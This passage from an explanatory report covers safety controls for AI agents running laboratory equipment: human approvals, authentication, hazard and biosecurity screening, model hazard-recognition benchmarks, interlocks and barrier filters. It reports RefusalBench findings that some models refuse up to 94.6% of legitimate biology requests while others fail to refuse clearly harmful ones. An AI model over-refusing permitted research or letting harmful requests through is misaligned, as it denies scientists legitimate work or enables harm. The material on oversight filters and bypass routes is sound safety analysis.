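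The Oak Ridge system comes closer to this. A researcher can change the run at any time by giving the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The change goes through the same software as the agent's own decisions, so it appears in the same log and must stay within the approved safety limits. However, the agent has to translate the instruction, and if it misreads "three more measurements" as "thirty more", the software will accept the error as long as thirty is within the limits. Showing the researcher the translated change before it takes effect would catch this.

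A person must also be able to withdraw permission. Turning off the Toronto execution switch takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything, and the Duke operators can revoke a human-issued permit at any time.

When a script passes the Duke filter's simulation, the filter stores the approval so that an identical script can skip the simulation next time. Suppose a heater's upper limit is 120 °C, and a script that heats to 110 °C passes. If the operator then lowers the limit to 100 °C, the script can still run until the operator also deletes the stored approval. Wang and colleagues accept this because re-simulating every script after each change would slow routine tuning. One alternative would be to store the version of the limits with each approval and repeat the simulation only if someone tries to run the script under newer limits.

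The Duke laboratory also kept a route around the filter during its initial deployment. Developers often need one to repair a system, but while it exists, the filter's permits don't control everything that reaches the equipment.

### Whose permission the agent uses

Each permission has to belong to a particular user or program, and authentication establishes which one is making a request. Without it, any program on the network could claim to be the approved agent, and even careful limits would protect very little.

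The Toronto system requires users to log in, and the agent can access only the projects that its user can access. It records each action under the name of the user who owns the project's online workspace. Several researchers may share that workspace, so the log could show the owner's name even when a colleague typed the request. At the Advanced Light Source, the login also identifies the individual user. The Duke laboratory lets its agent connect only to the filter, and records every call and approval in a log whose existing entries cannot be changed.

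How authorisation works is less clear for Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the launch announcement described physical safeguards but gave no details of authentication, permissions for different roles, or logs of the agents' actions. These controls may already exist or come later, but a laboratory that connects a furnace without them would have to trust everyone with access to its network.

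Roles matter because people who share equipment rarely need the same permissions. A student might be allowed to start a campaign under existing limits, while only the laboratory manager can raise the maximum temperature. An agent working for the student should have no permissions that the student lacks. If it runs under the manager's login because that was easier to set up, it can do things that the student cannot.

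### Consent to the unforeseen

The main objection to campaign approval is that people approve actions they can't foresee. This was a minor problem in the Toronto campaign, since the researcher could have listed every permitted measurement on one sheet of paper. It would be much more serious if a later version could choose which reactions to prepare, as the team hopes. A person who approves a list of ten reagents has also approved 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. With five permitted temperatures, those 165 combinations become 825 experiments. Each reagent may be safe by itself, but the approver is unlikely to have considered every mixture.

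Asking about each experiment might not solve this, because people who receive constant requests start to approve them out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans they see. In a test, paid participants blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

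Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most human approvals with automatic checks, so it had an interest in the result. Most of the single requests were probably harmless, which would make a high approval rate correct. People may also reject a plan because they dislike its style rather than because they see a danger. Still, the comparison suggests that people engage more with a plan than with another small request.

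How much this matters depends on the number of requests. Thirteen in one night would have been a nuisance to the researcher in Toronto, who would probably still have read them. The accelerator experiment involved about 60 moves per magnet device, and an operator who had to approve each move would soon stop reading the requests.

The two approaches work best together. A person can approve a whole campaign of actions whose consequences they understand, and require separate approval for anything new or irreversible. For the heater, the chemist could approve any temperature between 60 and 90 °C with three named solvents. The agent could run all night within those limits but would have to ask before using a fourth solvent.

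## Checking a proposed experiment for danger and misuse

When an agent asks to use a fourth solvent, the chemist has to consider whether the equipment will run the protocol correctly, whether the experiment could hurt somebody nearby, and whether anyone could use the product to do harm. A valid command shows only that the machine will accept it. If the new solvent is diethyl ether, the heater will still accept "set 80 °C", even though the ether will boil and its vapour ignites very easily. The command also doesn't show what the mixture will turn into or who wants the product.

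### A flawless protocol for the wrong experiment

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses AI agents to turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. It tests the instrument code in a simulation before anything runs. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that the simulation might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. But it would also pass an error-free protocol for something that nobody should make.

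Turner quotes James Zou, whose commentary accompanied the AutoDNA paper in *Nature*: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Zou says that screening experiments before they are run is a key safeguard as more people gain access to such laboratories.

Biosecurity concerns theft and deliberate misuse, while biosafety concerns accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* says the two overlap because tracking dangerous materials and restricting who can handle them reduce both risks. It also describes a "grey zone" of hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that may work with dangerous materials without meaning any harm. Screening for bad intentions would not flag them, so somebody also has to check whether they can do the work safely.

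A simulation can include some chemistry. VERID, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), stores a table of incompatible chemicals and limits on container volumes and stirring speeds, and rejects dangerous combinations before a run. These checks address some of the danger to people nearby, but VERID's developers still treat biosecurity as a separate layer.

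It is uncertain how much a system like AutoDNA would help someone with bad intentions. Turner notes that people built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved no cells or animals and did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that debates about misuse often confuse giving someone information with carrying out experiments for them. Agents are increasingly good at planning and running robotic workflows, but they still struggle with hands-on technique and open-ended troubleshooting. If that is right, an agent adds most to what a person can do when it comes with a working laboratory, which makes the laboratory a sensible place to screen.

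### How well models recognise hazards

Using a language model is the obvious way to speed up screening. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The best model answered 86.55% of the text questions correctly, but the best score for identifying the hazards in a scenario was 67.85%. Multiple-choice questions are easier partly because they list the correct answer, whereas someone reviewing a real proposal has to think of the hazards themselves.

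The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, but the models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so the scores date from 2024 and early 2025.

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on whether they could plan safely as well as answer questions. They recorded scenes at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. From these scenes they built 164 tasks and assigned each task one of four risk levels. A robot may proceed with a harmless task, but it must check its work on a low-risk one, stop and alert someone if the hazard is moderate, and refuse if it is severe.

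The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In a separate, more open-ended test, they had to name what was unsafe in a scene, explain what could go wrong and write a plan. The safety score below averages the results of the open-ended test. The last column shows how often a model rated a moderate or severe hazard too low.

| Tested in March 2026 | Multiple choice | Safety score | Plans matching the experts' | Serious hazards underrated |
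|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in the field | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 41.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.6% | 48.9% | 52.4% | 40.0% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 40.2% | 45.7% |

People's scores fell by less than 5 points between the two tests, whereas GPT-5.2's fell by almost 23. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score in the table but underrated nearly half of the serious hazards, so a laboratory could make a bad choice if it picked its screening model by multiple-choice score.

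Small differences between the models mean little. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a set of about 70 tasks, in which case Gemini 3 Pro would have beaten Claude 4 Sonnet by only two tasks. Sun and colleagues also made some odd choices in building the test. They used GPT-5.2 to help write the tasks on which they later tested it, and GPT-4o to grade some of the open answers. GPT-4o gave its own plans 78.4% for being workable and safe, but only 32.9% of them matched what the experts would have done. A plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, but probably not often enough to explain that gap.

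The models also listed many hazards that the experts had not. GPT-5.2 identified 70.4% of the unsafe factors on the experts' list, but only 41.8% of the factors it gave were on that list. Some of the others may have been real hazards that the experts left out. The rest would be false alarms if a laboratory used the model for screening.

The problem was partly visual, as the models paid too little attention to transparent glassware. Sharper images and close-up views from the wrist cameras helped. A screener that reads a written protocol doesn't have this problem, so LABSHIELD is better evidence about a robot planning its own work than about software reviewing a proposal. The scenarios in LabSafety Bench are closer to a written review, and the models also missed a lot in those.

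The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model the safety rules helps. In LABSHIELD, scores fell substantially when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety constraints from the instructions. But when Zhou and colleagues let models look up documents before answering, the answers often got worse, a result that Turner discussed in *Contextual Distraction* (2026). The constraints in LABSHIELD were written for its tasks, whereas a search can return pages that are only loosely relevant. A short list of a laboratory's own rules may therefore work better than access to a library of safety manuals, although neither team compared the two.

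All these scores will soon be out of date. The agent in the Toronto campaign used Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in either benchmark and may well do better. To find out, a laboratory would have to test the model on its own protocols, including some dangerous ones with known answers.

### How a chemical-safety check works

The Toronto team's campaign lacked a hazard assessment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the team suggests adding one with El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that researchers described in June 2026. Other published tools and ordinary university practice show what such an assessment involves.

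The check starts with a list of everything in the experiment, including the expected products and waste. For the heated flask, that means the starting materials, the ether, whatever forms at 80 °C and the vapour that escapes. A reviewer who looks only at the order form will miss the reaction products and the vapour.

The next thing to check is the hazard of each substance. The Globally Harmonized System (GHS), an international scheme for labelling chemicals, has standard codes for physical dangers such as fire, for harm to health, and for harm to the environment. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a test of the safety of molecules that AI systems design, sorts 68 of these codes into five levels. Extremely flammable and explosive substances are at the top, and those that may cause drowsiness or an allergic reaction are at the bottom. A substance can have codes at both levels. Ether, for example, is extremely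 flammable and can also make people drowsy, so a sensible check would use the most severe code. The lowest level also includes substances that corrode metal. That ranking is reasonable for people, but the staff of a laboratory with many metal robots might want to rank these substances higher.

An AI agent searching for new compounds will propose many molecules that have no hazard label to look up. Toxicologists can estimate the danger of such a molecule from the known effects of similar chemicals, a method called read-across. The *O-QT assistant* (2026) uses several AI agents to interpret data from the OECD's read-across software and write a report. An estimate is much better than no information, but even the most similar known chemical may not be very similar to the new one.

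The reviewer then has to consider the substances together. A simulation can hold a table of incompatible pairs, but such a table doesn't cover mixtures of three or more. Quantity matters as well. If a chemist scales a reaction from 1 millilitre to 1 litre in a vessel of the same shape, it produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times as much surface to lose it through. A mixture that only warms up in a small well could therefore boil over in a flask, and the reviewer couldn't tell this from the labels on the bottles.

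The University of Waterloo's *Health and Safety* guidance has people analyse each step of a procedure and then all the steps together. This catches hazards that arise only from a combination of steps, such as a flammable vapour from step 2 that is still in the hood when the hotplate comes on in step 5. People then reduce the remaining risk in a fixed order: remove the hazard, contain it with equipment, set rules for the work, and use protective clothing last. In the example, the chemist should first look for a solvent that boils above the reaction temperature. Gloves are a poor solution, particularly if the person who needs them is a cleaner who comes in the next morning.

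SciGuard, which Nanowerk (2025) describes, screens requests to a chemistry model for misuse. It assesses what the user seems to want, checks guidelines and regulations, and looks up the substance in chemical safety databases before allowing or blocking the answer. It would allow a question about handling a laboratory solvent but block one about making a banned compound. This is useful for a chatbot, where the harm comes from the answer. An agent that runs equipment could start a harmful experiment without anyone asking a suspicious question, so the check would also have to cover the protocol itself.

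The check needs at least three possible outcomes: approve the experiment, refuse it, or ask a person. A system that can only approve or refuse has to guess whenever the evidence is unclear.

### Screening a customer who is somewhere else

In a university laboratory, the person who proposes an experiment usually has a supervisor who knows them. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, and its staff may never meet them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in July 2026 that combining AI agents with cloud laboratories could reduce the expertise needed for advanced biological research.

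The slow process of taking on a new customer currently gives cloud labs some unintended protection against misuse. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes Tessa Alexanian's remark that starting with one is more like establishing "a client relationship" than opening an account and placing an order. Staff who spend weeks setting up a project learn who the customer is and what they want. If labs make signing up as easy as online shopping, they will have to replace those conversations with a deliberate check.

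Large shared research facilities have screened visiting scientists' experiments for years, and their procedures would suit an AI agent's requests quite well. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, the form in the *Experiment Safety Overview* requires users to list everyone taking part, including people off site, describe what they will do, identify the hazards, and name a spokesperson who will be present. An agent's request would need the same information, plus the name of whoever is responsible for the agent, because identifying the requester only as an AI should not be enough.

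Unclear cases should go to people with the right expertise. At the European Spallation Source in Sweden (ESS, 2023), members of a review committee examine each experiment before the committee meets to discuss its hazards and controls. The members and the chair then sign a safety document, which records who agreed to what, before the experiment can proceed. For an agent's experiment, the laboratory should also keep the exact protocol that the committee saw, because the agent could revise it in seconds.

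Turner reports that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, discussing AutoDNA, worried that people set up an operation and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. That answer is reasonable, but these safeguards still had to be added, and the demonstration had not tested them.

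Le Cong, who leads the LabOS project, suggests in GEN adding a sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." He also wants people to judge the risk of sensitive steps, such as editing a human gene. The rule is good, but separate software should enforce it by comparing each requested action with the approved protocol and blocking any that isn't in it until a person approves.

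Turner argues that biosecurity tests should cover the complete system and let agents act, rather than only produce text. Testing the language model alone can't show whether the screening detects risky or prohibited experiments and classifies them correctly before they run.

### What is compulsory

A laboratory's duty to protect its own staff has a much firmer legal basis than any duty to screen its customers. Sun and colleagues based their tasks on the laboratory standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which employers must follow. The standard applies to an employee standing beside a flask of hot ether whether a person or an agent chose the temperature. It covers chemical exposure at work but not what a customer might later do with the product.

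The best-known check for misuse is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Many companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with lists of dangerous ones. The technology site Stuff describes this screening as "mostly voluntary" in the United States, where the Trump administration revoked a 2023 executive order on AI that contained biosecurity provisions. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2026 would make screening mandatory, though it doesn't yet address AI-designed sequences that current methods miss. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also calls screening uneven across the industry and asks for a standard system. Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they bear the cost of checking and may lose customers to companies that check less carefully.

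Facilities can make screening compulsory by contract or house rule even where the law does not. Under SER-CAT's *Experimental Safety Approval Form (ESAF)*, scientists using its X-ray equipment cannot begin work without an approved form. For software that controls a laboratory, screening still depends largely on the developer. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists protocol validation, resource limits, human approval and checks for controlled chemicals as safeguards that a system can include.

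### Refusing too much, or too little

Refusal by the model itself is the simplest protection against misuse, but it is a poor basis for a laboratory's policy because refusal rates vary so widely between models. In May 2026, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic's *RefusalBench* gave 19 models 141 requests about legitimate biological research. The requests came in groups of three with the same framing: one harmless, one borderline, and one "dual-use", meaning the work could also serve a harmful purpose. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

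Models at either extreme are useless as screeners. A model that refuses 94.6% of all requests must refuse at least 84% of the harmless ones, which make up a third of the total. A model that refuses 0.1% lets almost everything through. Brkic and colleagues also included 15 requests that any model should refuse, and three models did not refuse all of them. Replacing one model with another could therefore change which experiments a laboratory allows, even if nobody decided to change that.

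False refusals delay useful research, and scientists who are often wrongly refused will look for a laboratory with looser checks. Human review is also slow. SER-CAT asks for its forms at least two weeks before each period of work, while an agent can finish a campaign overnight. One form covers the whole period, so the wait comes only once. A cloud laboratory could likewise review a family of similar experiments once, then review again only those that introduce a new substance, a larger quantity or a different purpose.

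The automatic check should be stricter when missing a dangerous proposal would do more harm. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 proposals a month, of which 10 are dangerous, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each one the software flags. At a moderate setting, the software catches 9 of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, so the 108 reviews take 36 hours. At a stricter setting, it catches all 10 but wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, and the 307 reviews take about 102 hours. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. Here, catching one more dangerous experiment takes another 66 hours of a specialist's time each month. That time is better spent elsewhere if the experiment would only stain a bench, but if it could cause an explosion or produce a dangerous pathogen, the laboratory should spend the time or stop accepting that kind of work.

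## Physical limits enforced outside the AI

Even strict hazard screening will sometimes pass a dangerous experiment, and a harmless experiment can become dangerous when a probe slips or a valve sticks. A laboratory therefore needs limits that still work after everyone has approved the plan. These limits range from a spring-loaded valve to software that recalculates a heater's permitted power many times a second. A more complex limit can take more into account, but it also depends on more sensors, models and settings that can be wrong.

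### Limits that need no software

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes a spring, and a rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, treats both as the last protection in high-pressure work because they operate even if the whole control system fails. Similarly, a steel block at the end of a rail physically stops a moving carriage. These devices are crude, however. A relief valve does not stop the reaction that raised the pressure, and the vapour it releases has to go somewhere safe.

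A laboratory can also choose equipment that can't release enough energy to do serious harm. This is particularly useful for processes that happen too fast for a person to react. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which heats a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

Another option is to leave a machine unconnected. In the Duke laboratory, Wang and colleagues gave the agent no interface to the oven that supplies atoms for the ion trap. The agent's scripts can name a valve that admits oxygen, but the software filter rejects those scripts. The oven is better protected, because a mistake in the filter's settings could give the agent access to the valve but not to the oven.

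### Interlocks and driver limits

An interlock that keeps a furnace off while its door is open can be a simple switch in the power circuit. If the same rule exists only on a distant server, a lost connection could disable it. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes laboratory control software developed in China that keeps interlocks and time-critical control on computers inside the laboratory and uses the cloud for scheduling.

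Software interlocks can also account for how far a procedure has progressed. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether each command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible. The gate stops a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube, a conflict that a door switch could not detect.

The main weakness of driver limits, such as those in the Model Hardware Standard, is that they usually apply to one device at a time. At Duke, several channels can feed the same laser beam, so the combined power can be too high even when each channel is within its own limit. An operator has to anticipate this and add a limit on the total power.

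### Simulation as a gate

A simulation can find problems that appear only when commands run in sequence. VERID, which Google researchers built around a robotic liquid handler, keeps a software copy of the equipment, called a digital twin, and updates it as work proceeds. The twin records where each plate is and how much liquid each well should contain. Before the robot moves, VERID runs the agent's commands on a copy of the twin, then checks them again against the current state just before sending them.

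In one experiment in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm, but the trough was 71.2 mm long. The simulation rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips, which spanned 63.0 mm.

The simulation also passed commands that spoiled measurements. In a series of dilutions, each step should have carried half of the dye forward, but dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells and the robot carried forward 68–70%. An operator found the cause by watching a video of the wells. In another experiment, a film of concentrated dye inside the tips added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer, an error of about 41%. VERID's simulation tracks volumes but doesn't model how liquids settle or cling. These errors were harmless with food colouring and water but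 could be serious with a toxic reagent.

The simulation at Duke has a different gap, because it has to assume what the instruments will measure. For example, its simulated light detector always returns a count of zero. If a script lowers the power after a zero and raises it after any other count, the simulation never tests the higher power. Checking every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no readings give more than a million paths through a script.

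Wang and colleagues therefore vouch only for scripts whose operations don't depend on readings taken during the run, and their filter rejects scripts that visibly break this rule. The agent can still adapt by reading the results and writing another script. This works well for calibrating a laser, but a reaction that might overheat halfway through a script needs a quicker response.

In a test, the Duke filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts and blocked every request to push a listed device past its limit, even when a script reached the limit through many small steps. However, the filter's simulation doesn't yet reproduce every advanced feature of the devices, so the filter could approve a script that behaves differently on the real hardware.

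### A filter that corrects commands

*Safe-SDL* proposes protecting equipment during a run with a filter between the AI and the hardware that adjusts commands as conditions change. The laboratory first defines an allowed operating region, which covers temperatures, pressures, positions and anything else that matters for safety. *Safe-SDL* calls this region an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars.

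A function h(x) then measures the safety margin, where x is the current state of the equipment. The state is safe if h(x) ≥ 0 and unsafe otherwise. For a vessel with a limit of 80 °C, h = 80 − T, where T is its temperature in °C, so the margin is 5 at 75 °C and −2 at 82 °C. A laboratory with several limits needs a function for each, and all of them must be at least zero.

The filter has to act before the margin runs out, so it limits how quickly the margin can shrink:

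dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The designer chooses α, which must be zero when h is zero and increase with h. The margin can therefore shrink quickly far from the limit, slowly near it, and not at all once it reaches zero. If some available command always satisfies this condition, h is called a control barrier function.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions* that an earlier, stricter version of the condition never let the margin shrink. Under that version, a heater could not warm a flask from room temperature, because every extra degree reduces the margin.

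Several commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to the AI's request:

minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u_AI is the command the AI requested and u is the command the hardware receives. A request that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged.

### Working through a heater

Suppose that the vessel's temperature follows this equation, with time in seconds and u as the heater's power in percent:

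dT/dt = −0.01(T − 20) + 0.02u

The vessel loses heat to a room at 20 °C and gains heat from the heater. At full power with no limit, it would eventually reach 220 °C.

Let α(h) = 0.02h, so that the margin can shrink by at most 2% per second. At 75 °C the margin is 5, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 °C per second. The vessel is losing 0.55 °C per second to the room, so the heater may supply up to 0.65 °C per second, which takes 32.5% power. The filter therefore cuts a 100% power command from the AI to 32.5%, but passes a 25% command unchanged.

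At 80 °C, the filter allows no further rise in temperature. The vessel loses 0.6 °C per second at that point, so the filter allows at most 30% power, which is just enough to hold the temperature steady. In this example, the highest permitted power at T °C is 70 − 0.5T percent.

The choice of α affects how early the filter reduces heating power. With α(h) = 0.02h and constant requests for full power, the vessel takes about two minutes to warm from 20 to 75 °C, compared with about half a minute without the filter. With α(h) = 0.2h, the filter would allow full power until about 73 °C and then cut it sharply. It would also have to recalculate often, because if it updated only once a minute, a vessel starting at 20 °C would reach 110 °C before the first correction.

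The filter can also change the experiment. *Safe-SDL* claims that the smallest correction preserves the scientific intent, but if a chemist wants to study how rapid heating affects a mixture, a filter that slows the heating prevents that study. Ren and colleagues designed PUDA to return errors to the agent, and a filter should likewise report each correction. Otherwise the agent may attribute the result to rapid heating that never happened.

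### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the mixture begins to react and produces enough heat to warm the vessel by 0.3 °C per second. The filter's equation doesn't include this reaction. At 80 °C the filter still allows 30% power, and the temperature continues to rise. The filter reduces the power as the vessel gets hotter, but if the AI keeps requesting 100%, the vessel settles at 95 °C. The heater is still running at 22.5% because the filter's equation predicts that the vessel is cooling.

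The guarantee depends on the model of the process. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that under a small but lasting disturbance, the system is guaranteed to stay only within a larger region, which grows with the disturbance. In this example, the vessel exceeds the limit by 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15 °C. With α(h) = 0.2h, it would exceed it by only 1.5 °C.

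A steady 0.3 °C per second is also a mild case, since many reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the reaction added more than 0.6 °C per second at 80 °C, the temperature would keep rising even with the heater off. The filter would have no permitted command, and the vessel would need active cooling.

A faulty sensor can be worse than a missing reaction. If the probe falls out and reads 20 °C, the filter allows 60% power indefinitely, and the vessel heats up toward 140 °C. The table shows the temperature at which the vessel would settle under several limits on the same heater when the AI always requests full power.

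| Limit | Normal heating | Reaction adds 0.3 °C per second | Probe falls out and reads 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 °C | 250 °C | 220 °C |
| Driver caps the power at 30% | 80 °C | 110 °C | 80 °C |
| Thermostat cuts the power above 80 °C | About 80 °C | About 80 °C | 220 °C |
| Barrier filter, α(h) = 0.02h | 80 °C | 95 °C | 140 °C |
| Barrier filter, plus a cut-out at 120 °C with its own probe | 80 °C | 95 °C | No higher than about 120 °C |

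For this heater, the power cap and the thermostat together would keep the vessel at about 80 °C in all three cases, without a barrier filter. However, the cap's protection depends on how quickly the vessel loses heat. If somebody wrapped the vessel in insulation that halved its heat loss and the thermostat also failed, 30% power would eventually heat it to 140 °C. The cap also slows heating, so the vessel takes about four minutes to reach 75 °C.

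A barrier filter is more useful when the safe command depends on several changing quantities. A robot arm, for instance, can move quickly in open space but must slow down well before it reaches a wall, because it can't stop instantly. Even then, a simple limit with its own sensor is worth keeping as a backup.

### A transaction with six steps

The filter deals with commands from moment to moment. *Safe-SDL* also proposes a procedure for whole operations, which it models on database transactions. For heating a flask to 80 °C, it would work like this:

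1. **Request:** The agent asks for 80 °C, and the software logs the request and the reasoning behind it.
2. **Lock:** The software reserves the heater so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Simulate:** A digital twin predicts the whole course of the heating, including any overshoot on the way to 80 °C.
4. **Test:** The software compares the prediction with the limits and allows for uncertainty in the model.
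5. **Execute:** The heater starts, and the software aborts the operation if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm:** The software checks that the flask is close enough to 80 °C, then releases the heater.

A failure during testing or execution aborts the operation and leaves a record of what happened.

Comparing the predicted and measured temperatures during execution could catch the unexpected reaction. At 80 °C the model predicts a steady temperature, but the flask would warm by nearly 3 °C in the next ten seconds. If the software detected this and switched the heater off, the reaction alone would keep the flask at only about 50 °C. Detection depends on a working probe and a tolerance tight enough to flag the difference.

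*Safe-SDL* also includes a "rollback" after a failed operation. In a database, a rollback restores the previous entry, but a physical action often can't be fully undone. A robot can return a vial to its rack, but it can't separate two reagents that have reacted or recover a sample that an instrument has destroyed. It can cool an overheated flask, but the product may already have decomposed.

A rollback can make the records less accurate. *UniLabOS* updates its record of a transfer only after the devices confirm it. Otherwise, it restores the old record and reports an error. If a pump stalled after moving 4 of 10 millilitres, the restored record would show all the liquid still in the first bottle. The next operation could overfill the second bottle unless somebody measured both bottles first.

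For an irreversible step, checks beforehand matter much more than rollback. A laboratory also needs to plan how to limit any damage, for example by keeping a cold bath ready or adding a reagent slowly enough to stop partway.

### What has run on real equipment

In what *Safe-SDL* calls a "documented intervention", an AI proposes adding a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the AI revises its plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The example is chemically sensible, but *Safe-SDL* doesn't identify the reaction or provide any measurements. It also leaves empirical results from deployment to future versions.

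*Safe-SDL* attributes this kind of protection to UniLabOS, which has run on four real set-ups. One of them made 5.3 grams of an organic compound in two reaction steps. However, the *UniLabOS* paper reports neither a control barrier function nor an intervention against overheating. The two papers also use the abbreviation CRUTD for different procedures. In *UniLabOS* it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, operations on the laboratory's records and materials.

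UniLabOS did demonstrate a simpler form of automatic protection. While running equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, it detected a surge in dissolved solids that could damage the catalyst. The software changed the operating mode, and the current fell from 1.5 to about 0.69 amperes until the water quality recovered.

| Component | Evidence |
|---|---|
| *Safe-SDL*'s operating region and barrier filter | Proposal, with no hardware results |
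| *Safe-SDL*'s six-step transaction | Proposal; UniLabOS has run a related but different procedure |
| VERID's simulation of volumes and positions | Ran with a real liquid handler, using only dyes and water |
| VERID's rules on incompatible chemicals | Part of the design, with no reported test |
| VERID's biosecurity screening | Future work |

The evidence for VERID is therefore much stronger than for *Safe-SDL*, but it covers mechanical and accounting mistakes rather than dangerous chemistry. VERID's developers don't report how many unsuitable commands the simulation rejected or missed, so one well-explained rejection is poor evidence of its reliability.

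*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) builds on *Safe-SDL* and proposes a more demanding evaluation, in which researchers would deliberately introduce faults. That would be a good way to test the filter, but the work is still only a design and a test plan.

### Hazards that the limits leave out

Limits protect only against the hazards their designers included. A filter that keeps a vessel below 80 °C would still let ether boil, and pressure needs a separate limit. The limits therefore have to change with the vessel's contents as well as the equipment.

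Wang and colleagues describe a filter that blocks any device missing from its settings and refers the request to a person. But in their summary of the tests, they report that channels outside the settings pass unchecked. A laboratory that copies the design should run its own tests of how the filter handles unlisted equipment, particularly after connecting something new.

Sensors can also miss a hazard even when working correctly. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced a by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued to the next reaction and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement, since another identical mass spectrometer couldn't have distinguished the two compounds either.

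*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* calls for "safe termination" when all the sensors fail, an unknown reaction begins or a hazard lies outside the model. Switching off a heater is usually safe, but at Duke, turning off the electric field that holds the ions would lose all of them. Somebody has to decide beforehand which state each machine should go to, and the equipment has to reach that state without relying on the model that has just failed.

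### Who may change a limit

Someone can change a limit in a settings file from 80 to 100 in a second, without the tools and usual shutdown needed to change a relief valve. *Safe-SDL* assigns the research plan to scientists, the limits to safety engineers and compliance officers, and reliable enforcement to equipment suppliers and the engineers who install the system. This division makes sense because a scientist in a hurry has a reason to raise the limit. In a small laboratory, one person may do all three jobs, so a colleague should at least have to confirm any change that relaxes a limit.

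*LabGuard* (2026) describes another way to set limits, a system that translates laboratory rules from ordinary language into checks on a robot's actions, though its developers tested it only in a simulated laboratory. A rule such as "keep flammable liquids away from heat" doesn't specify a distance or a temperature, so whoever approves the translation is also approving the numbers it uses, even if they never look at them.

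*Safe-SDL* also suggests research into systems that widen their own operating region as they gain experience, with checks that this doesn't increase the risk. This would be useful in a laboratory that studies unfamiliar reactions, where the first limits are likely to be too cautious. But the software shouldn't be able to move the boundary by itself. It could propose raising the limit from 80 to 85 °C, show the results of earlier runs, and leave a safety engineer to enter the new number.

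## Keeping workers safe beside AI-driven robots

People near a robot walk about, lean over and reach for things, so a limit that protects them has to allow for their movement, unlike a temperature limit for a stationary flask, which can stay the same for a whole experiment. Factories have traditionally put a fence around the robot. Without a fence, the two main ways to prevent injuries are to keep people far enough away for the robot to stop before it reaches them, or to allow contact but limit its force and pressure.

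### How far away is far enough

Engineers call the distance method speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot has to stop if anyone comes nearer than a minimum distance. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work near people, includes a formula for that distance. At constant speeds it becomes:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

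- S is the minimum distance between the person and the robot.
- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches.
- T_r is the reaction time, which the system needs to detect the person and start braking.
- T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
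- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

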